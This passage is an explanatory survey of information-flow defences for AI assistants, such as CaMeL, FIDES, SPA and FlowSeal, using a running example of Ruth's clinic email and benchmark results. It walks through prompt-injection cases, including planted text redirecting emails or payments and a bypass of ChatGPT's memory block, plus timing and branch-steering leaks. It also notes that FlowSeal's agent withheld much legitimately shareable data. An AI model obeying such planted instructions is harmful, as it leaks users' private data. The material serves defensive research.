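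Under these rules alone, labels can only become more restrictive, so a usable system needs authorised exceptions. Declassification is a decision to release data to a recipient its label excludes, which adds the recipient to *R*(*x*). Endorsement is a decision to trust data from an untrusted source, which raises *T*(*x*) to 1.

### A worked example: the clinic's email

Ruth asks her assistant to read the clinic's latest email, check her diary for a clash and tell her sister the appointment time. The table gives the label of each piece of data, assuming that Ruth writes all her own diary entries and doesn't accept invitations automatically.

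| Data | Permitted readers | Trust | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request | Anyone | 1 | Ruth typed it, and it contains nothing secret |
| Her sister's address, from Ruth's contacts | Ruth, her sister | 1 | Ruth entered it |
| The clinic's email | Ruth, the clinic | 0 | Its sender and recipient may read it, and an outsider wrote it |
| The diary | Ruth | 1 | Ruth wrote it for herself |
| The appointment time, taken from the email alone | Ruth, the clinic | 0 | It has the email's label |
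| A message written after reading the email and the diary | Ruth | 0 | {Ruth, clinic} ∩ {Ruth} = {Ruth}, and min(0, 1) = 0 |

An ordinary assistant has both the email and the diary in its context window when it writes to her sister. The message may say only "Thursday at ten", but the software can't determine which parts of the context the model used, so it labels the message as if the model had used all of them. The message then fails both tests, because her sister is not among the permitted readers and the decision to send it came from a context that included the clinic's email, so *T*(*c*) = 0. If the email contained a hidden instruction to send the diary to a stranger, the same two tests would also block that message.

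Now suppose the software uses Ruth's request and her contacts to decide whether to send the message and to whom, before any model reads the email. A separate step then extracts the time. This gives *T*(*c*) = 1, so the integrity test passes. The software still blocks the message, because the time has the label {Ruth, clinic}, which doesn't include her sister. Ruth has to release only one value, "Thursday 10 December, 10:00", to her sister. The rest of the email, which might name the department or the medication, keeps its label, and so does the diary.

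Ruth may find it odd to be asked, since she has just told the assistant to pass on the time. A system can instead treat her request as permission to release it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) permits a tool to send data if either the decision to do so is based on trusted input or the recipients may already read the data. Researchers call this robust declassification, because an outsider's text can't trigger the release.

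It saves Ruth a prompt, but she hasn't seen what the extraction step produced. If the email caused that step to return a diagnosis instead of a time, her sister would receive the diagnosis. The software can reduce this risk by accepting only a date and time. A field limited to quarter-hours in the coming year has 365 × 96 = 35,040 possible values, so it can carry at most about 15 bits of other information.

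### Dual LLM: one model plans and another reads

The example depends on preventing the email from influencing the decision to send. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes doing this with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model processes untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and keeps untrusted text in named variables. The clinic task, leaving the diary aside, would run as follows.

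1. The controller gives Ruth's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the clinic's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the appointment time in VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model orders the controller to send VAR2 to Ruth's sister. The controller puts in the actual text and sends it.

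Nothing the clinic wrote reaches the model that chooses the actions. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that the software can verify as one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's output could also persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

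Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a more serious gap. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in those actions. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to send a document to a client whose address is in shared meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text in the notes can make it return a thief's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps Ruth wanted but sends the document to the thief.

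### CaMeL: a program with permissions on every value

Google DeepMind researchers presented CaMeL, their defense against prompt injection, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the Python language.
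2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see the values that come back.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to each value, which record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits them.
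5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the capabilities against a policy for that tool. If the call doesn't comply, the system can refuse it or ask the user.

This solves the problem in the meeting-notes case. The interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes, and a policy can require every email to go to a trusted recipient. Ruth would be asked about an unfamiliar address before any email was sent.

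The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the request but not the contents of the mailbox. Extracting a date is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model might be small enough to run on Ruth's own computer.

The drawback is that the plan has to cover whatever the assistant may encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie notice or a failed click can interrupt any step. The agents' plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark with ordinary tools, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

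### FIDES: labels throughout the agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one action at a time.

1. The software labels every message and tool result, and keeps a running label for the planner's context.
2. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context has, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see the other parts of the result.
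3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable.
4. If the planner has to read the contents itself, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the label of those contents, which limits later actions.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels of the decision and the arguments against the tool's policy.

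A planner that works step by step can choose its next step based on what it finds. If Ruth asks for a calendar entry only if someone has proposed a meeting, the quarantined model can return yes or no, and the planner can read that answer before continuing. FIDES can record an answer's type in the label. A policy may then let a yes from an untrusted email lead to a calendar entry, because a yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to contain a planted instruction. Free text has no such limit.

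A short answer can still decide something important. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release. The answer "yes" is only one bit, but the source may have no right to approve the release. A policy that accepts short answers should therefore specify which sources may decide which questions.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

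| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The benchmark recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but the researchers corrected the attack counts by hand and attributed these three to scoring errors or to actions that the policy permitted. The checks explain the corrected counts of zero, since FIDES without them could still open a variable and follow instructions it found there. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent made it less useful. Keeping untrusted text in variables recovered much of that loss, except in travel, where many tools could run even after the agent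 had read untrusted text.

More capable models use the variables better. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better still, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

The CaMeL results come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and compared it with Randori, an agent they had built in their own programming language for agents.

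| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, label checks always on | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 430 of 432 |

The 48 runs are 16 tasks repeated three times, so the utility figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more either way. But CaMeL's policies also cut completion to 18 of 48 runs with a second model, and Girrens and Wang found a similar drop in SPA, which also writes its whole plan first. SPA's flow checks reduced successful attacks to zero but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%.

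The security figures make all such designs look somewhat safer than they are. The labels matter in only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack. In the other 97, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. If Ruth asks for a summary of her transactions, for example, a plan written beforehand contains no payment for an attacker to redirect.

There are a few attacks that labels cannot stop. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file. Randori had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Without endorsement, the software would block the attack, but it would also block payment of a genuine bill. In CaMeL's original evaluation, an attack of the same kind succeeded, and CaMeL's designers did not count it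 among the attacks the system was meant to stop.

Another recurring "success" is a scoring error. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested an agent called TACIT and recorded one successful attack across the four groups of tasks. In that attack, text planted in a hotel's reviews recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

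### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. Take any sequence of actions the agent might carry out, and let *g* be its combined effect on stored data. If two sets of data *d*₁ and *d*₂ look the same to an outsider, then so must the results:

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

This prevents the agent from copying a secret into something the outsider can read. It doesn't cover which sequence the agent carries out, and that choice may depend on a secret. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), which commercial models rarely are.

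The researchers deliberately chose the weaker property. They argue that non-interference would effectively forbid an agent from doing anything visible to outsiders after using a tool that might read private data. For a personal assistant, that would rule out nearly every useful task. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking data on Android phones, have made the same compromise.

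Garby and colleagues question whether the compromise is necessary. They prove a form of non-interference for every program in their language, including programs that a model writes during a task. Because models choose their output partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an outsider sees. It doesn't cover what the outsider might learn from a run that never finishes. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, which applies to the same interpreter that runs the agent.

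The theorem allows for endorsement, which Randori needs for some tasks. Endorsing untrusted data weakens the integrity guarantee but leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. For example, endorsing a forged bill may lead to a wrong payment, but it doesn't give anyone permission to read Ruth's medical notes.

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its designers described a formal treatment as a "crucial direction" for later work. Such a treatment matters because rules that sound right can fail through one overlooked feature of the software that applies them. Garby and colleagues found, among other flaws, that placing an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted.

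All of these guarantees assume that certain parts of the system can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues list the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted for their own system, for FIDES and for CaMeL. Text that Ruth pastes into a request is therefore trusted too. The guarantees do not cover a malicious tool such as the one in SPORE, though a careful policy could treat the tool's supplier as a recipient and withhold data that the supplier is not allowed to read.

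FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless by default and checks labels only before tool calls. This is unsafe in an app that loads images from outside servers. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can check every action, including the final reply. For a personal agent, the developer should either check every action or make sure the app loads nothing from an address the model wrote.

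### Who writes the labels and policies

Even a correct program enforces the wrong rule if its data is mislabeled. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but nobody protecting a real mailbox knows in advance where attacks will appear. The researchers suggest more practical sources of labels. An email's label can list its sender and recipients as the permitted readers, and mail servers can often verify the sender's address.

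Writing policies takes even more knowledge of the tools. Girrens and Wang observe that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that its security then depends on somebody writing each tool's policy correctly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant misleading data. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% against an agent with no defence. None succeeded in a strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's choices. The paper adds that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings than in a test.

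The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection is not fully solved, that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that frequent questions may tire them into approving everything. Willison welcomed the design as the first credible defence of its kind, but he was "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about policies and hoped for well-chosen defaults.

A vendor could supply most of those defaults for a personal agent. They would let the senders and recipients of mail read it, and let only the user read the diary and notes. Only text the user typed and contacts the user entered would count as trusted. Ruth would then only have to decide on particular releases, which she can understand without knowing the policy language.

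*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) offers a more readable way to write the rules. In its system, FORGE, a single rule can require the software to refuse an external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. FORGE can also translate instructions from ordinary language into such rules. Someone still has to check that the translation matches what the user meant, because the guarantee covers only the rule as written.

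Private data can also leak when each individual rule is correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, warns that CaMeL can't rule out harm from a combination of flows that the policy permits individually. Ruth may reasonably let a client see her free hours each week, but a year of that data could reveal a regular hospital visit.

### When labels spread too far

Labels tend to become more restrictive as a task goes on. Suppose Ruth's assistant reads an email from the clinic, one from her client Dana and one from her accountant in the same context. The permitted readers of anything it writes next are

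{Ruth, clinic} ∩ {Ruth, Dana} ∩ {Ruth, accountant} = {Ruth}

The assistant can no longer reply to any of the three, even to confirm an appointment. The context is also untrusted after the first email. This explains why label checks reduced the ordinary agent's score on the Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

Keeping each email in its own variable prevents much of this, as the FIDES results show, but it works only if the planner can decide what to do next without reading the contents. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depends on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. It is easy to secure a request to forward the clinic's email to Ruth's own archive, but not a request to do whatever the accountant's email asks, because that email has to influence the actions.

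Developers can also try to label the model's output more precisely. One method, which Costa and colleagues mention but didn't use, finds which earlier messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone, so that it takes on only their labels. FORGE also tracks what each action may have depended on. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE was as secure as information-flow control, within the normal variation between runs, and completed substantially more tasks.

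Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom built FIDES, reply that critics have unfairly measured how much security reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Studies count a task as failed if the secure agent can't complete it without help, but they compare that agent with an ordinary one that never needs permission, even though real products do ask for it. The researchers therefore let every agent ask for approval. The ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action, and the others only when an action failed the label check. The table shows the results with o3-mini.

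| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia is an improved version of FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them, and it must justify opening a variable before doing so. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

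The argument is persuasive for a product that would otherwise ask the user to approve every action, but less so for one that seldom asks. The researchers also assumed that people would refuse any harmful action they were asked to approve, so the approval figures don't measure how well a busy user would decide.

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email from Ruth's accountant lists ten jobs, she can read and endorse the email, and the assistant can do all ten without asking again. This saves her effort but makes each endorsement riskier, because if an attacker has added an eleventh job and she overlooks it, her endorsement authorizes that job too.

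The researchers left out the equivalent for confidentiality because they thought releasing private information depends too much on the situation for a blanket decision. Prudentia instead asks the user about the particular message. In the clinic example, Ruth would approve sending the time to her sister, and the email itself would stay restricted.

### What control flow and timing still reveal

As UMPeek showed, an agent's choices can reveal a secret that it never states. Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her sister the time only if the diary shows no clash. The message contains nothing from the diary, so it satisfies explicit secrecy. But if her sister knows the arrangement, she can infer that Ruth is free if the message arrives, and that Ruth probably isn't if it doesn't. Non-interference would forbid this, even though each run reveals only one bit.

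CaMeL is designed to cover such cases by labelling whatever the program does after a decision that depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a value only if the program actually changes it. A value that the program leaves unchanged because of a secret reveals just as much about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label it. Denning and others knew of this problem in the 1970s.

A second leak occurs outside the interpreter. When a CaMeL program fails, the surrounding software has the model try again. Whether a policy stopped an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and the tracking doesn't limit how many bits leak over repeated attempts. CaMeL censors error messages because they can carry information, but it has no formal guarantee that this prevents leaks. Randori avoids the problem by rehearsing its plan on invented data, where failures reveal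 nothing about the user, before running the plan on the real data.

Outsiders may also be able to influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's designers, call this branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can deceive the model that reads the screen, so that the agent follows a permitted branch in the wrong circumstances. Labels offer little help with agents that work by clicking, because a click's position on the screen doesn't show whether it will close a notice or open a malicious site. Cross-checks with a second model or the page's underlying code make the deception harder but don't rule it out.

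Timing reveals information in a similar way. If the assistant pauses for Ruth's approval only when her diary is full, her sister can learn something about the diary from a late message. Costa and colleagues leave timing and the size of network messages outside their model, so their proof doesn't cover either.

These leaks are small compared with a stolen mailbox, and an outsider usually needs to know how the assistant works to interpret them. They matter most when the secret is small, such as whether Ruth has a particular illness or whether her house is empty. In the clinic example, Ruth can avoid the leak by asking the assistant to send her sister the time in every case and to report any clash only to Ruth.

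## Keeping flow limits in force across sessions and recipients

The clinic example fits within one task, so the software can discard its labels afterwards. A personal agent also saves results, summarises them and reuses them months later. If the labels don't stay with the data, a diary entry that only Ruth may read can become an unlabelled memory, which a later tool call could send to anyone.

### How restrictions disappear and how they accumulate

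A memory store with no field for labels loses them immediately, but this is easy to fix. Restrictions are harder to preserve in summaries, because they can be lost when the wording changes. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who approves sending a report to one recipient. If a summary records only that the user approved the report, a later task may send it to other people. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence.

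A restriction can also get lost when one program passes a permission to another. In a second example from Zhou and Zhang, the user allows the agent to send a summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service would then deliver the summary to Bob, even though it checks the permission correctly.

Keeping every label, on the other hand, restricts too many tasks. Suppose strangers could have written a fifth of the entries in Ruth's memory store, and each search returns five entries. If the search picked entries at random, the chance of retrieving at least one untrusted entry would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or roughly 67%. About two in three tasks would start out tainted, and a rule like the one in *Trojan Hippo* would stop the assistant from sending email in any of them. A profile that loads in every session is worse, because one sentence from a stranger's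 email taints the whole profile and every later task until someone removes or endorses that sentence.

### SPA: planning from descriptions of earlier results

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that reuse earlier results. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and save the details. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. An attacker has put their own account number on it, so the agent could pay the attacker even if it ignored every hidden instruction.

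SPA handles each request in five steps.

1. The planner, a language model, receives the request, the user's earlier requests, the list of tools and a description of each saved result. It doesn't receive the results themselves.
2. The planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: fetch a saved result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process some text, show something to the user, branch, or repeat.
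3. The software works out the label of every value in the plan and compares it with the limits of each tool. Anything inside a branch also takes on the label of the data that decides the branch. If any tool call would break a limit, the software rejects the whole plan.
4. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the approved plan exactly as written.
5. The software saves each new result with its label and a description that the planner wrote in step 2. When a later plan fetches the result, the label comes back with it.

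On Tuesday, the planner's input indicates that one saved result contains the invoice details, but it doesn't include the account number. The resulting plan would fetch the details and pass the number to the payment tool. The software rejects the plan because the number came from an untrusted document, so no money is sent.

The planner can safely see the descriptions because they were written before the agent opened the invoice. The description "Details of the Acme invoice" is the same whether the invoice is genuine or forged. An untrusted memory therefore restricts only the plans that use its contents, and the rest of the store can stay available.

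SPA never revises a plan. If a plan fails a check or a tool returns an error, the request ends and the user has to ask again. Girrens and Wang chose this because a planner that received error messages could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. But if one item in a reply to the user breaks a limit, SPA blanks out that item and delivers the rest.

The check would also block payment of a genuine invoice, and SPA has no step in which the user can endorse the saved number. SPA treats what the user types as trusted, so the user could confirm the number with Acme by phone and type it into a new request. This is sensible for a payment but would be tedious for every address or date that arrives by email.

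To test SPA, Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. They planted each attack at the start and scored the outcome after the last request. They compared versions of SPA, all running on GPT-5.4-nano, and did not test rival defences.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees saved results | 65.9% | 0.6% |
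| No label checks, planner sees descriptions | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions but not the installed tools | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The version in the last row guards against malicious tool descriptions. A model invents the tools that the request seems to need, and the software tries to match them with real ones. Most runs failed at this matching stage.

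The security figures are weak evidence for persistent labels. Few attacks succeeded even without label checks, because writing the whole plan first stops most of them. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack hardly tests delayed memory poisoning. In two of the attacks recorded as successful with label checks on, SPA had rejected the plan, so these may be scoring errors.

The loss of utility is much clearer. With label checks on, about 45% of runs ended because the software rejected a plan, typically one that passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. The memory worked fairly well. When an earlier request had saved the right result, later plans fetched it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them. Girrens and Wang suggest that separate labels for each field, separate limits for each tool argument and a narrow form of endorsement could recover some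 of the lost tasks.

### Taking the release decision away from the model

SPA assumes that the person making the request is honest, but when Ruth's assistant corresponds with other people, that person may be the attacker. Shim and colleagues got past the identity checks from Zhang and Yang's simulation study by disguising requests for private data as ordinary work.

They trace this to using one model both to interpret the request and to decide whether the privacy rules apply to it. After another round of automatic improvements to the instructions, the three disguised attacks still obtained between 39.7% and 69.7% of the private items.

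Their defence, FlowSeal, uses software that the conversation can't influence to intercept every tool call. Before the agent starts work, someone registers each sensitive record, listing its owner and the people who may receive it. Ownership details from mail, contacts and document permissions can supply some of this information automatically.

The software then tracks taint by checking each email or document the agent reads for registered records and noting which ones the agent has seen. A summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on.

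When the agent tries to write or share something, the software classifies the destination given in the tool call. It allows the call if the recipient is on a trusted list and refuses it if the recipient is on a blocked list. Everyone else counts as unknown, including a colleague with a plausible reason for asking.

For an unknown recipient, the software checks whether the agent has seen any records that the recipient isn't allowed to receive. If it has, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and outputs either "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so the attacker's explanation of why the data is needed doesn't reach it directly.

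The release check therefore still depends on a model's judgement, and FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality excludes cases in which that model wrongly answers "safe". But the attacker can no longer stop the check from running, and the model has a much narrower question to answer. The proposed text could still contain words meant to mislead the model, and FlowSeal's resistance to this is unknown because Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection.

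The attack disguised as joint work on a shared page was repeated with three models running the agent. The table shows the share of private items that leaked.

| Model running the agent | Identity-checking instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 61.9% | 0.6% |

Under FlowSeal, DeepSeek-V3.2 leaked 2.3% of items to the request to clean up a mixed list and 2.2% to the attack that used two channels. It completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 44.7% under the identity-checking instructions. The 72.4% figure covers only this model. A simpler set of instructions led to slightly more completed requests, 75.9%, but leaked 31.8% of items to the joint-work attack.

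Most of FlowSeal's usefulness depends on the separate model. When a rule that always returned "blocked" replaced the model, the leak rate stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless requests. With a rule that always returned "safe", utility rose to 79.4% and the leak rate to 24.9%.

In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list-cleaning attack extracted 34.7% of items from an agent using PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence whose warnings the agent could ignore, and none from an agent using FlowSeal. The trial counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could have missed paraphrases. Shim and colleagues also warn that an attacker might split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

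### Enforcing limits in databases and between agents

An agent's memory is often stored in a database, which can enforce some limits itself. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes FlowGuard, which lets an administrator write rules about which rows may contribute to an answer. When an agent sends a query, FlowGuard adds the relevant rules to it. The database then either omits results that break a rule or stops the query, regardless of the agent's intent.

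One of their example rules stops public users from seeing statistics based on fewer than three people. Another lets a result reach the agent only if every row used to produce it has passed a check for injected instructions. A personal agent could use a rule like this to keep strangers' text out of the context window, so that retrieving memories wouldn't taint the session. The rule would also hide legitimate facts found in unchecked emails.

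Rules that check each query separately can't stop someone from combining several answers. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant share average monthly fees with a trade association, as long as each average covers at least three clients. The average for four clients is £500, and the average for three of them is £400. Both answers comply with the rule, but together they reveal that the fourth client pays 4 × £500 − 3 × £400 = £800.

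Summers and colleagues leave open how to enforce flow limits across several queries. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a system called GAAP that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, the kind of record such enforcement would need. FlowGuard's researchers tested only its speed, not its resistance to attacks, and found that it added almost no time to most queries.

Restrictions can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, which keeps untrusted values away from the planning model. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database made the messaging agent email the details to an outsider as well.

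Each agent followed its own rules, but the messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole request, including the text planted in the summary. The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction field, which the receiving planner reads, and a data field, which the planner can pass on but not read. The software rejects a request if its instruction depends on anything a tool returned. The data keeps its labels when it moves to the next agent.

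The researchers ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's added improvement is small, but every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is probably too easy to show how well the strongest models would resist attacks designed for them.

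On a second benchmark, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate fields reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for those two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no rules about who may receive data, so their results cover planted instructions but not private data sent to the wrong person in a legitimate message.

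### Finding a permitted way to finish a task

An agent that knows the rules in advance, as Prudentia does, can sometimes avoid breaking them. Kolluri and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and also on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where the agent had to comment on or upvote a post while other users' text contained planted instructions. Depending on the model and site, these instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

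These tasks suited Prudentia because it could comment or vote without reading what other users had written. Ruth's assistant usually has to read a client's email to know what the client wants, so approvals would be harder to avoid.

Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent should compare plans before it asks for permission. For example, Ruth's assistant could add up her invoices on her own computer or upload them to an online service. If it proposed only the upload, the software could confirm that the upload needs Ruth's permission but wouldn't show that the assistant could add up the invoices without uploading them.

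When a restriction blocks the main task, the system in *APPA* (2026) can continue the work in an isolated branch, which keeps the restricted text out of the main context. But the isolation covers only what the model reads. If the branch has already sent a message or changed a file, closing it doesn't undo that action.

### Who may release data, how much and how often

All these designs sometimes need declassification, and the person entitled to authorise it isn't always the agent's user. FlowSeal sends the request to the owner of the record. If Ruth's assistant needs to send Dana's tax figures to a lender, the request should go to Dana, unless Dana has already authorised Ruth to decide. A system that asks only its own user would let Ruth release the figures without Dana's approval.

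Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information and authority also applies to recipients. An agent can look up an approved recipient's address in a trusted directory, but if a document contains an instruction to copy in someone else, following it would be a new disclosure that needs its own approval.

A narrow release limits the damage if the person approving it makes a mistake. FlowSeal's consent request specifies the records, recipient, purpose and channel, and approval makes the recipient trusted for those records only. The software has to enforce that limit carefully, because anything sent to a recipient on the general trusted list skips the release check.

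An approval should also expire. After Ruth approves a message, it may wait in a queue while the recipient's address changes or she changes her mind, so the software should check the approval again just before sending. Withdrawing access stops the agent from reading the source again, but it doesn't delete copies the agent has saved or recall anything a recipient already has.

The table suggests release rules for Ruth's assistant.

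| Data and recipient | Who approves | What the approval covers | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment time, to her sister | Ruth | One date and time | For another appointment |
| Medication, to her clinic | Ruth | The current list, sent to the clinic's verified address | If the list or address changes |
| Dana's accounts, to a lender | Dana, or Ruth if Dana has authorised her | The figures for one application | For another lender or purpose |
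| A sister's illness, to anyone | Her sister | The exact sentence | Every time |

These rules would be tiring if every message led to an approval request. On AgentDojo, Prudentia with o4-mini needed roughly one approval for every four completed tasks. If Ruth's 30 emails a day resembled the benchmark's tasks, she would see about eight requests a day. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related actions into one clearly limited request. Reuse suits the clinic better than the lender because the clinic needs the same information repeatedly.

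An agent can also ask for consent too rarely. Shim and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the request was legitimate and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the items it should have shared, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with the other defences. It asked an average of 0.71 times per run, while the others asked about once. This caution helps keep FlowSeal's leak rates low, but it could leave Ruth's clinic without her medication list.

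### Evidence from products

Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Computer Use relied on people to confirm consequential actions. Some consumer assistants also have coarse flow limits, such as ChatGPT's block on using memory after using a connected account. Radware's ZombieAgent attack got around that limit because the block applied to the order in which ChatGPT used the features, not to the data itself.

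The evidence for SPA, FlowSeal, FlowGuard, multi-CaMeL and Prudentia comes from benchmarks, speed tests and, for FlowSeal, a small trial with test accounts. None of these tests used a commercially available personal assistant, so they don't establish how well persistent labels would work over months of ordinary use. FlowSeal does look practical to add to a product, because it needed only a thin layer of software between the agent and its tools, with no changes to Gmail or Notion.

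Sending labels to another company's agent would be harder. According to Zhou and Zhang, current standards for connecting agents and tools cover identity and broad permissions, but limits on individual actions need additional mechanisms. Ruth's assistant could label her medication list "for the clinic only", but the clinic's agent could still pass the list on if it doesn't recognise the label.

Vendors may use labels internally without saying so. A buyer can ask whether a saved memory keeps its source's restrictions after the agent summarises it, and which software checks those restrictions before the agent sends a message. If the vendor answers that the model is instructed to respect them, the product has the weakness that Shim and colleagues exploited.

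## Testing whether an agent leaks

Finding out how an agent actually handles private data takes a test, because a vendor's explanation covers only how it should. The tester gives the agent invented secrets and ordinary tasks, puts hostile text where the agent will read it, and records everything the agent sends out. The result depends heavily on the set-up. The same model can resist 99% of the attacks in one benchmark and follow most of those in another.

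### Preparing the accounts and the data

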